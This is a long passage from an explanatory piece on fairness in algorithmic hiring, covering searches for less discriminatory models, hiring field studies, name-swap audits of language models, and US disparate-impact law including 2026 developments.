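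The same freedom makes masking easier, because a developer can search for innocent-looking features that preserve a disparity. An employer would also find it hard to explain to a rejected applicant why it used this model when an equally accurate one would have selected them.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally good model with a smaller impact almost always exists. US law can make an employer liable for refusing such an alternative. The simplest way to search for one is to train many models, discard those that aren't accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on records kept out of training. The employer should then check the chosen model on another set of records.

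In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried a version of this without the accuracy filter. They retrained models on random resamples of the data or with new random numbers, and chose the one with the smallest gap out of 100. The table compares the chosen models with the average of the 100 models on fresh records from the Adult dataset. "Utility" is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

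| Model | What changed between runs | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the winner really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (possibly chance) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random numbers | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

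Only the random forests clearly improved in both fairness and accuracy, and their gaps shrank by a point or less. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with little initial disparity, no search reduced the gap significantly.

A more direct approach is to search for the model with the least disparity while keeping error rates within fixed limits. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) did this in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, and found on consumer-finance data that lenders' models could discriminate unnecessarily.

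### When to stop searching

The next model an employer trains might always be better than the last, so the employer needs a rule for when to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes training another model only while the expected reduction in the gap between groups is worth the cost. If every model comes from the same random procedure, the 61st has about a 1 in 61 chance of beating the first 60. If the best gap so far is 10 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10, so the expected gain is at most about 0.16 points. The paper's algorithm uses this kind of reasoning to guarantee, with high probability, a limit on the expected gain from training another model, and an employer could show that guarantee to a court.

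Researchers trained about four million models on census and mortgage data. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 people, and Hays and colleagues expect that larger datasets, which many lenders have, would produce models that differ less from one another and cost more to train. Retraining also leaves the labels and features unchanged, so an employer that stops after 60 models has not learned whether a better test or a different target variable would help.

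### Gains that vanish on new data

Choosing the best of many models favours lucky ones. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the employer tests each on a separate sample of 100 applicants from each group. By chance alone, the best would appear to have a gap of only about 3 points. (Models tested on the same people share some of their luck, so the effect is usually smaller.)

Models trained with a fairness constraint can also be less fair on new cases than in training. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested several such methods with neural networks on the COMPAS data and found this drop in all of them, especially when they had little data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that developers could exploit this by reporting a fairness gain that won't hold on new cases.

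The same problem affects anyone who challenges an employer's model. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects exactly the good employees in the old records and every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old records and no disparity on the new applicants, but it would be useless for future hiring. No measurement on those two datasets can rule it out. They therefore define a less discriminatory model as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate, and to have a significantly smaller disparity, on future applicants. Applying this definition requires judgment, for example about whether the model is too complex for the amount of data.

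### Can anyone show that no better model exists?

Laufer and colleagues calculate the accuracy above which base rates alone rule out an equally accurate model with no gap in selection rates. In the running example, the limit is 94%, the same figure as in Zhao and Gordon's bound. The employer's model is only 72% accurate, so the employer can't attribute its disparity to base rates alone.

But the employer may not be able to build the better model, because the calculation allows rules that depend on each person's true outcome, which no employer knows in advance. With only the four bands, the employer still faces the two-point loss. Laufer and colleagues also distinguish alternatives that are mathematically possible from those that a developer could find.

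They also prove that deciding whether a better alternative exists is NP-hard, even with full information about the population, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a long list that add up to an exact total. Getting close to the total is much easier, and an efficient method can likewise come as close as one likes to the smallest possible gap. An employer with full information therefore can't use this result to excuse a large avoidable disparity, though real employers have only samples.

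When only a sample is available, whether a better model exists is a statistical question. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test of the hypothesis that no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. If the sample is small, failing to reject this hypothesis would be only weak evidence that no such alternative exists.

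### The cost of more information

Larger samples bring diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues model a group's error rate with n training records as

αn^(−β) + δ

where α, β and δ are numbers estimated from the data. The first term shrinks as n grows, but δ remains. If β is one half, cutting the first term in half takes four times as many records. For a group that makes up a tenth of new hires, 1,000 more performance records would mean hiring about 10,000 people, unless the employer recruits from that group specifically or explores, as in the study by Li and colleagues.

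New features can reduce δ, but people have to provide them. Dutta and colleagues consider the objection that collecting more data from disadvantaged people burdens the group it is meant to help. They reply that job applicants, unlike people under surveillance, seek the opportunity willingly, and that many would welcome an interview instead of an automatic rejection. Employers can also collect the new information from everyone.

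That is a good defence of a short skills test or a second interview. It is weaker for medical history, family circumstances or social media activity, because someone who needs a job may not feel free to refuse. Asking everyone the same questions doesn't burden them equally, since an unpaid day of tests is harder for an applicant with two jobs or young children. An employer may therefore reasonably decide not to collect a feature that would improve both fairness and accuracy.

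## What do studies of hiring show?

Employers faced a conflict between accuracy and fairness long before they used machine learning. Personnel psychologists, who study how organisations choose staff, describe it as a conflict between a selection test's validity and the diversity of the people it selects.

### Validity and diversity

Validity here means the correlation between applicants' test scores and their later job performance, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. On many of the most valid tests, especially tests of cognitive ability, average scores differ greatly between majority and minority applicants. Psychologists measure this difference in standard deviations and call it d.

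Employers often combine several tests, so they can choose how much weight to give each one. Suppose a cognitive test has a validity of 0.5 and a d of 1. A structured interview, which asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale, has a validity of 0.4 and a d of 0.2. (These figures are invented.) If the two scores are uncorrelated within each group, giving them weights w₁ and w₂ produces a combined score with

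validity = (0.5w₁ + 0.4w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

d = (1.0w₁ + 0.2w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

The table shows results for several weightings. The ratios apply when the employer selects half of the majority applicants. The last column shows validity with a weaker cognitive test.

| Weights, test : interview | d | Ratio of selection rates | Validity if the test's own is 0.5 | Validity if the test's own is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
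| 5 : 4 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3 : 4 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Interview only | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only the interview on its own passes the four-fifths rule. Its selection-rate ratio is 0.84 when the employer takes the top half of majority applicants, but falls to 0.69, which fails the rule, when the employer takes only the top tenth.

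Employers used to look for good weights for combining test scores by trial and error. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007) offered a formal method in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*. It finds the weights on the Pareto frontier, where an employer can't improve the quality of its hires without increasing the disparity between groups. The employer has to supply each test's validity, the correlations between tests and the differences between groups, either from a study of its own staff or from published averages.

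*Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact* (Potosky, Bobko and Roth) says the method requires organisations to give up some validity in the hope of reducing adverse impact. *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2008) stresses that the trade-off arises because the two goals are different, not because they are opposed. In the example, using only the cognitive test gives a validity of 0.5 and a d of 1. Adding the interview, with weights of 5 to 4, raises validity and lowers d.

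An employer that estimates the weights for its hiring tests from its own staff may get them wrong. With 100 employees, a measured validity of 0.3 has a margin of error of almost ±0.2, so the employer could easily mistake the weaker test for the stronger one. Its "optimal" weights would then do worse on new applicants. Fairness constraints in machine learning extend the same weighting from a few tests to hundreds of features, so they need far more data to avoid this problem.

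### A smaller trade-off after 2022?

The published averages have changed too. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that selection tests are still useful but considerably less valid than psychologists had thought.

The dispute is about a statistical correction. Many validity studies test people the employer has already hired, whose scores may vary less than applicants' scores. A narrow range of scores weakens the measured correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. For example, if applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees', a measured correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers systematically overcorrected, and that studies of current employees should not use this correction without credible evidence about the range of applicants' scores.

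The revision also changed which tests look best. SIOP, the field's professional society, says in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor. This change makes the trade-off smaller. In the last column of the table, the weights that predict best are 3 to 4 instead of 5 to 4, which already reduces the gap. Moving to weights of 1 to 2 then lowers validity by only 0.01, compared with 0.06 when the cognitive test had a validity of 0.5.

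Some psychologists think it is too early to downgrade cognitive tests. They argue that Sackett and colleagues omitted an often-needed correction and did not account for differences in job complexity. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by the same group, adds that employers should consider both a test's average validity and how much that validity varies between studies. A test that predicts well on average may predict poorly for a particular job.

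### Learning about people the company rarely hired

Weights fitted to past employees are least reliable for the kinds of people an employer has seldom hired. The "exploring" model built by Li and colleagues addresses this problem. Their data covered 88,666 applications to one company from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters there rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

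The standard model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model used

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

where uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are unusual in the training records. Someone with an estimated chance of 6% and an uncertainty of 8 points would score about 22%, ahead of someone with a 10% chance and an uncertainty of 2 points, who would score about 14%. The bonus shrinks as the model learns more about similar people, so a group keeps its gains only if its members turn out to be good candidates.

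Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants in the test period. The table shows the earlier results along with how these applicants' selection rate compared with that of White and Asian applicants, calculated from that 13% figure.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Ratio of selection rates | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.68 | 10% |
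| Standard model | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 2.09 | 27% |

An employer choosing between the two models would face a trade-off, because the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was five points lower. Under the exploring model, Black and Hispanic applicants were also about twice as likely as others to get an interview, so the four-fifths rule would flag a disparity against the other applicants.

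Li and colleagues also ran the exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell to 14%, which was close to their share of applicants and still above their share of the interviewees recruiters chose. The model selected more Asian applicants and fewer White applicants, leaving White applicants with a selection rate only about three-quarters that of Asian applicants.

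The large gains in hiring rates are only estimates. Li and colleagues also ran a more conservative test on people who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The standard errors are large, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But the test clearly shows that the standard model disfavored Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 4% of its high scorers and 14% of its low scorers.

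### A randomised trial of résumé screening

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a live trial at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of these automatically got an interview, while the rest went to the recruiters as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

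Recruiters working alone interviewed about half of the algorithm's picks. Automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had withdrawn. The extra interviewees matter because the algorithm chose them and the recruiters would have rejected them. Cowgill calculates their pass rate by dividing the increase in passes by the increase in interviews. For example, if each group had 100 candidates, with 50 interviewed in one and 80 in the other, and the 30 extra interviews led to 11 extra offers, the pass rate would be 11 ÷ 30, or 37%, the rate Cowgill reports.

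These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. Counting lines is crude, since a good programmer may write less code, but colleagues reviewed every contribution. Few other measures in this field capture actual work.

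There is much less evidence on diversity. Cowgill writes that the algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. But the 2020 draft gives no figures for women or minorities, and its section on differences between types of candidate is blank.

The trial also only added interviews, so it cannot show whether people whom the recruiters liked but the algorithm scored poorly would have done well. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so the algorithm's picks did not take jobs from other candidates, as they might have at an employer with a fixed number of posts.

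### Why inconsistent recruiters can help

In the company's training data, everyone it had not interviewed counted as a failure. In the earlier example based on Rambachan and Roth's work, the same labeling led a model to reproduce the manager's prejudice. Cowgill attributes the better result here to recruiters being inconsistent as well as biased.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a graduate of an elite college, who has a 20% chance of passing the interview, and a graduate of another college, who has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers elite colleges, but on a whim picks the other candidate 30% of the time. The records then show a success for

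- 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the elite graduates
- 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the others

An algorithm trained on these records always picks the other candidate, correctly. But if the recruiter had picked the other candidate only 10% of the time, the figures would be 18% and 6%. The algorithm would then always pick the elite graduate and do worse than the recruiter, who sometimes chose well by accident. The algorithm's choice changes when the recruiter's rate of picking the other candidate crosses 25%.

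Whether a model corrects a bias or makes it permanent depends partly on how erratic the old decisions were. The argument holds only if recruiters' erratic choices are unrelated to candidates' real quality. It also fails if the people who grade the interviews are too biased against one type of candidate, however erratic the recruiters are.

### Is the human process the right comparison?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein have argued that an algorithm should be compared with the human process it would replace. Cowgill agrees, and shows that looking at the algorithm alone can be misleading. An algorithm might penalize inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters had penalized it more.

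An employer that rejects an algorithm because it is imperfect could be keeping a worse method of selection. Both hiring studies support this view to some extent, because the recruiters in them performed poorly. Li and colleagues compared the top half of interviewed applicants as ranked by the standard model with the top half as ranked by a model of the recruiters' choices. Where the rankings disagreed, the company hired 17% of the applicants favored by the standard model and 7% of those favored by the recruiter model.

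But comparing an algorithm with human recruiters does not always give a clear answer. In Li and colleagues' study, the standard model was better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire but worse on diversity, so an employer would still have to decide which mattered more. An employer that compared the standard model only with its recruiters would also never discover the exploring model. The human process is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to use an algorithm at all, but an employer choosing which algorithm to use needs to compare algorithms with each other.

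Replacing recruiters with an algorithm also removes their inconsistency, and that inconsistency has some value to applicants. An applicant rejected by one recruiter may do better with the next, but an algorithm will reject the same résumé every time.

### Swapping names on résumés

Much recent research on language models in hiring uses name-swap audits rather than comparing the models with recruiters. Economists developed these audits to test employers by sending out identical résumés under different names and counting the replies. In the best-known studies of employers, résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

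*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the method to language models. The study generated 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers more groups, with 320 first names divided equally among eight combinations of race and gender.

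Audits this large can detect very small gaps. If changing the name altered one decision in 20, the margin of error on the gap in selection rates would be about 0.3 percentage points with 24,024 pairs. A statistically significant gap could therefore be too small to matter much to applicants, so it is worth checking the gap's size before its significance.

The results conflict. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that also reviews audits in other fields, describes one that found hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt. Another used 750,000 prompts and found that recommendations on hiring and salary favored White female-sounding names. A third found that advice was least favorable to Black women. But when Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication covering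 hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. (Without a correction, 36 comparisons would produce about two false alarms on average at the usual 5% level.)

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that asking a model to rate applicants rather than rank them could matter about as much as the applicants' demographics. This may partly explain why audits disagree. If a model gives two identical candidates 80.1 and 80.0 out of 100, the gap is trivial in an audit of ratings, but in an audit of rankings the same person wins every time. Chen and Xiao, who used ratings, found gaps of less than 0.13 points. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* describes an audit of rankings, using over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions, in which all three models preferred some names to others.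 Rankings may be closer to what happens when an employer has only a few interviews to offer, but real applicants are rarely identical, so a difference of 0.1 points would seldom decide between them.

### What a name-swap audit cannot measure

A name-swap audit tests whether a model treats the same résumé differently under another name. Because the candidates are fictitious and never do the job, the audit can't show whether the model picks good employees. A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass, even though its scores couldn't help an employer choose among them.

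Passing the audit does not rule out a disparate impact either. The model in the running example does not use names as input, so it would pass the audit but fail the four-fifths rule.

Researchers need real applicants and a record of what happened to them to measure a model's accuracy. If changing an applicant's name changes the model's score, that is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show how accurately the model predicts performance or whether it is equally accurate for each group.

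### AI scores and later careers

Avery, Ip and colleagues come closer to such a test in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026). They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters independently scored the 1,019 recorded interviews in the main sample. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool analysed only the transcripts, using an early language model, RoBERTa. The tool's makers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews.

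| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI tool's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The AI tool's shortlist had more women and minorities than the recruiters' did, but its selection rates for men and women were less equal. Women made the recruiters' top quarter at about 0.85 times the rate of men, which passes the four-fifths rule. Men made the AI tool's top quarter at about 0.64 times the rate of women, which fails it. Whether the AI tool corrected a bias against women or introduced one against men depends on whether its scores or the recruiters' scores better reflect ability.

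Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. When they considered both scores together, applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 6.8 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 0.9 points for the recruiters' score. The AI score predicted this outcome better, but neither score predicted it well. On its own, the AI score explained 2% of the variation in who had a new job or role, and the recruiters' score explained 0.6%.

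The difference between the two scores is also less certain than those figures suggest. It was significant only at the 10% level for new jobs and for unemployed applicants who found work. It was clear for seniority, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Fewer than half of the applicants had changed jobs, so the seniority measure often recorded a position they already held. None of these outcomes measures job performance. The interview platform is popular with large employers, so the AI score might predict who gets hired elsewhere partly because other companies use the same tool.

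Avery and colleagues suggest some reasons why recruiters did worse. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated with their scores for later answers at above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the AI tool, which suggests that first impressions carried over. Their scores also drifted over the working day and clustered between 3 and 4 out of 5.

The interview format separately affected how many applicants continued. Among applicants asked only to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% of those asked to attend a live online interview and 40% of those asked to record answers with no interviewer present. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, but there was no such difference among applicants asked only to confirm their interest. An employer that adopted the whole system could therefore lose proportionally more women than men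 before the AI tool scored anyone.

### When people make the final decision

An employer can also have AI conduct the interview and leave the decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes the jobs as entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines.

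Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Since the last two increases are almost the same, those who started work were about as likely to stay for 30 days as other new hires. Hiring more people who stay is useful to an employer, but it is not evidence of better performance. These figures do not compare demographic groups.

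When recruiters can see an AI recommendation, they may follow it. In Cowgill's trial, recruiters who did not know the algorithm's choice agreed with it for 60% of the candidates who had not withdrawn, while those who did know agreed for 85%. Following the recommendation helps if it is good. To study biased recommendations, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people assess candidates for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that preferred some races to others. They conclude that biased recommendations limit people's agency in screening résumés.

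Seeing AI scores can also reduce evaluators' bias. In earlier field experiments, Avery and co-authors found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but that the gap closed when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores.

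## What does the law require when an accurate model has a disparate impact?

In the United States, an employer can usually defend an accurate hiring model even if the model selects one group much less often than another. The employer has to show the model is related to the job, and can still lose if it refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, but applicants can still sue, and some states have added their own rules.

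### The three steps of a Title VII case

Congress wrote the steps of a disparate-impact case into Title VII in 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets them out, they are:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
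3. The applicant shows that an alternative practice would serve the employer with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

(The office advises federal agencies from within the Justice Department, and this is the June 2026 opinion mentioned in the first section.)

In the running example, an applicant from group B would start by showing the selection rates of 60% and 40%. The applicant also has to identify the practice that causes the gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that it was not enough to show that the workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly nonwhite and the other staff mostly white. This requirement could be a serious obstacle when a model uses hundreds of features. But the statute lets a court treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts.

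The employer then has to justify the model. In *Griggs*, the company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Under *Wards Cove*, applicants had to persuade the court that a practice was unjustified, but Congress moved that burden to the employer in 1991.

At the third step, an applicant might propose the work-sample test from earlier. When everyone in the 0.4 band took it, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% and the ratio of selection rates rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The employer could object to running 40 tests, and the Office of Legal Counsel thinks such costs count against an alternative. Selecting 60 people from each group is a much weaker proposal because it lowers accuracy to 70% and needs a separate threshold for each group, which another part of the same statute appears to forbid.

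### Why an accurate model will usually pass

In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst break the second step into three questions a court would ask: whether the trait the employer wants is related to the job, whether the model predicts that trait, and whether it is accurate enough. An employer can fail the first question by choosing a trait that doesn't matter for the job. For example, if a criminal record is irrelevant to a job, the employer would struggle to justify rejecting people because a Google search for their names brought up an advertisement suggesting that they had one.

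If a model predicts a sensible target, the remaining legal requirements are easier to meet. Courts disagree about how strictly to read "necessity". Some require a "manifest relationship" between the trait and the job, and others require a significant correlation with job performance. Under either standard, a test's predictions don't have to be perfect.

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines describe how an employer can prove that a model is related to the job. The employer can show criterion-related validity, meaning that the model's results correlate with job performance, or construct validity, meaning that the model measures a trait such as honesty and that the trait matters for the work.

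The model in the running example would pass a correlation test comfortably. Of the 100 people it selects, 72 are good employees, compared with 28 of the 100 it rejects. The correlation between the decision and the outcome is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, and with 200 people anything above about 0.14 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 people, the bar falls to about 0.02. A model could clear that if 51% of the people it selected were good and 49% of those it rejected were. An employer with enough records can therefore prove a significant relationship for a model that is nearly useless. (The Guidelines also ask for evidence that a procedure is useful, which such a model would probably lack.)

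Barocas and Selbst concluded in 2016 that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of data mining unless there is a practical way to show that its correlations are spurious. Data mining is designed to find correlations with the outcome, and an employer can use them even if they reflect old prejudice, other people's discrimination or flaws in the data.

The argument is strongest for the models they called "too good", which predict accurately from real differences between groups. They expected existing law to deal with faulty models more easily, at least in theory. In practice, a model trained on biased ratings would appear valid when tested against those ratings.

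There was less reason in 2016 to expect much from the third step, in which the applicant proposes an alternative. Researchers have since developed practical ways to search for equally accurate models with smaller gaps between groups, so an applicant may now have a real alternative to propose. But the applicant would normally need the employer's data to find one.

### Kim's reply: the statute already covers biased classification

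Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, thinks courts should not apply the old test mechanically. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), she argues that the text of Title VII directly prohibits what she calls classification bias. Employers commit it when they use algorithms or other classification schemes that sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality or disadvantage along lines such as race or sex. The statute says employers may not "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants in a way that deprives them of opportunities because of a protected trait.

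Kim objects mainly to the employer's defence. Courts developed it for tests that were supposed to measure workers' abilities, so they asked whether a test was valid and relevant to the job. Data mining begins with no theory of what makes a good worker and keeps whatever correlates with the target. Asking whether the model is "job related", in the sense of correlated with the job, is therefore "tautological". Kim would ask what the correlation means, and whether it is causal and so a reliable basis for predicting behaviour.

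Kim's test would catch some bad models. A link between good work and a pattern of social media use may vanish when fashions change, and an employer that can't explain the link has little reason to trust it. But a causal link can produce a disparity too. A long commute is a plausible reason to quit, so commuting distance might well pass the test even where it is a proxy for race.

The legal difficulty is the phrase "because of", which the Office of Legal Counsel reads as covering only actions that an employer takes because of someone's group. On that reading, the phrase can't directly ban biased effects. Kim could answer that *Griggs* already read Title VII to cover practices neutral on their face. But courts still use the three-step test, so her reading remains a proposal for changing the law.

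### Why an employer can't simply use two thresholds

Giving each group its own threshold is a straightforward way to close a gap between groups, but it is probably the riskiest way under US employment law.

In the 1980s, public employment offices in the United States often ranked applicants' scores on a general aptitude test against those of other people from the same racial group. Congress ended the practice in 1991 with a law that prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer would take a considerable risk by adjusting the scores of a model that reads résumés on the theory that the model isn't a "test", and it would also have to answer an ordinary claim of disparate treatment.

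Under the ban, a classifier may have to lose more accuracy to become fairer. In the running example, separate thresholds equalise selection rates at an accuracy of 70%, while lowering the threshold to 0.3 for everybody gives an accuracy of 68% and a selection-rate ratio of only 0.75.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) added a second restriction. New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The black and Hispanic pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

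The Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. A large gap in results wasn't enough, because the exams were related to the job and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. The Court also said that a proposal to give the oral exam more weight might have broken the 1991 ban on altering scores, because the results were already known.

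But the Court allowed employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares several sets of weights on past records and picks one before scoring applicants is therefore in a much better position than one that scores its applicants, dislikes the result and changes the weights.

### The federal retreat since 2025

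In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that this executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact as a legal theory.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 goes further. It argues that the fear of liability pushes employers into making decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. To keep Title VII constitutional, it says, courts should treat a disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that are likely to be intentional discrimination. Each of the three steps would become harder for applicants:

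- They would have to prove that the challenged practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- Employers would need to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed related to the job.
- An alternative would have to work just as well, including on cost, and if its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable the employer would win.

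Under this reading, very little of the law would apply to the kind of discrimination that Barocas and Selbst describe, because if a model picks up a disparity that nobody intended, there is no hidden motive to uncover.

The opinion draws some support from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Applying that reasoning to jobs is a big step, though. In *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, the Court said that good intentions do not save a practice that works as a "built-in headwind". Congress also stated in 1991 that it wanted to restore the meaning business necessity had before *Wards Cove*. For alternative practices, the statute refers to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. The opinion quotes *Wards Cove*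 on alternatives, although the language about cost comes from an earlier opinion by four justices.

The opinion is not a court ruling, and Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Applicants can still bring their own cases, and judges can disagree with the Justice Department.

The Uniform Guidelines are more vulnerable. According to the opinion, they demand too much proof, with 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of criterion-related validity alone. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts through a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates are targets and often slip. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines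 from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis.

If the Guidelines were rescinded, employers would lose an accepted way to prove their defence but could still face disparate-impact claims. The National Law Review article therefore advises employers to keep their validation records. Courts may continue to apply the Guidelines' principles, because these come from decades of research on testing and from Supreme Court decisions.

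The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, so an employer that openly favors one group has less protection than it had at the start of 2026. DirectEmployers (2026) explains that employers could defend an affirmative action plan by showing that they had relied on the guidelines in good faith, but this defense doesn't cover actions taken after the withdrawal. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that two Supreme Court decisions allowing some such plans still stand.

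### Altering the training data

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone (2019) argues that employers face a paradox because they must ignore protected traits to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Deleting the traits doesn't help much because other variables can act as proxies for them. Cofone suggests altering the training data to resemble the pool of people we would expect to see without structural inequality, so the sample would be deliberately unrepresentative of the real pool.

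Changing a few labels can raise the ratio of selection rates. In the earlier case of unfair ratings, the model rejected the whole 0.6 band because only 18 of its 40 people had good labels. If the employer changed two of the poor labels to good ones, half the band would have good labels and the model would select everyone in it, including the people from A. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

If the ratings were biased, the two new labels are corrections, and the model's real accuracy improves. The same labels would be false if the employer wanted to predict who stays and half of B's good workers really had left early. The model would then select a band in which only 45% succeed. Cofone's proposal accepts such changes where inequality caused the difference, so applying it requires deciding which inequalities an employer should undo.

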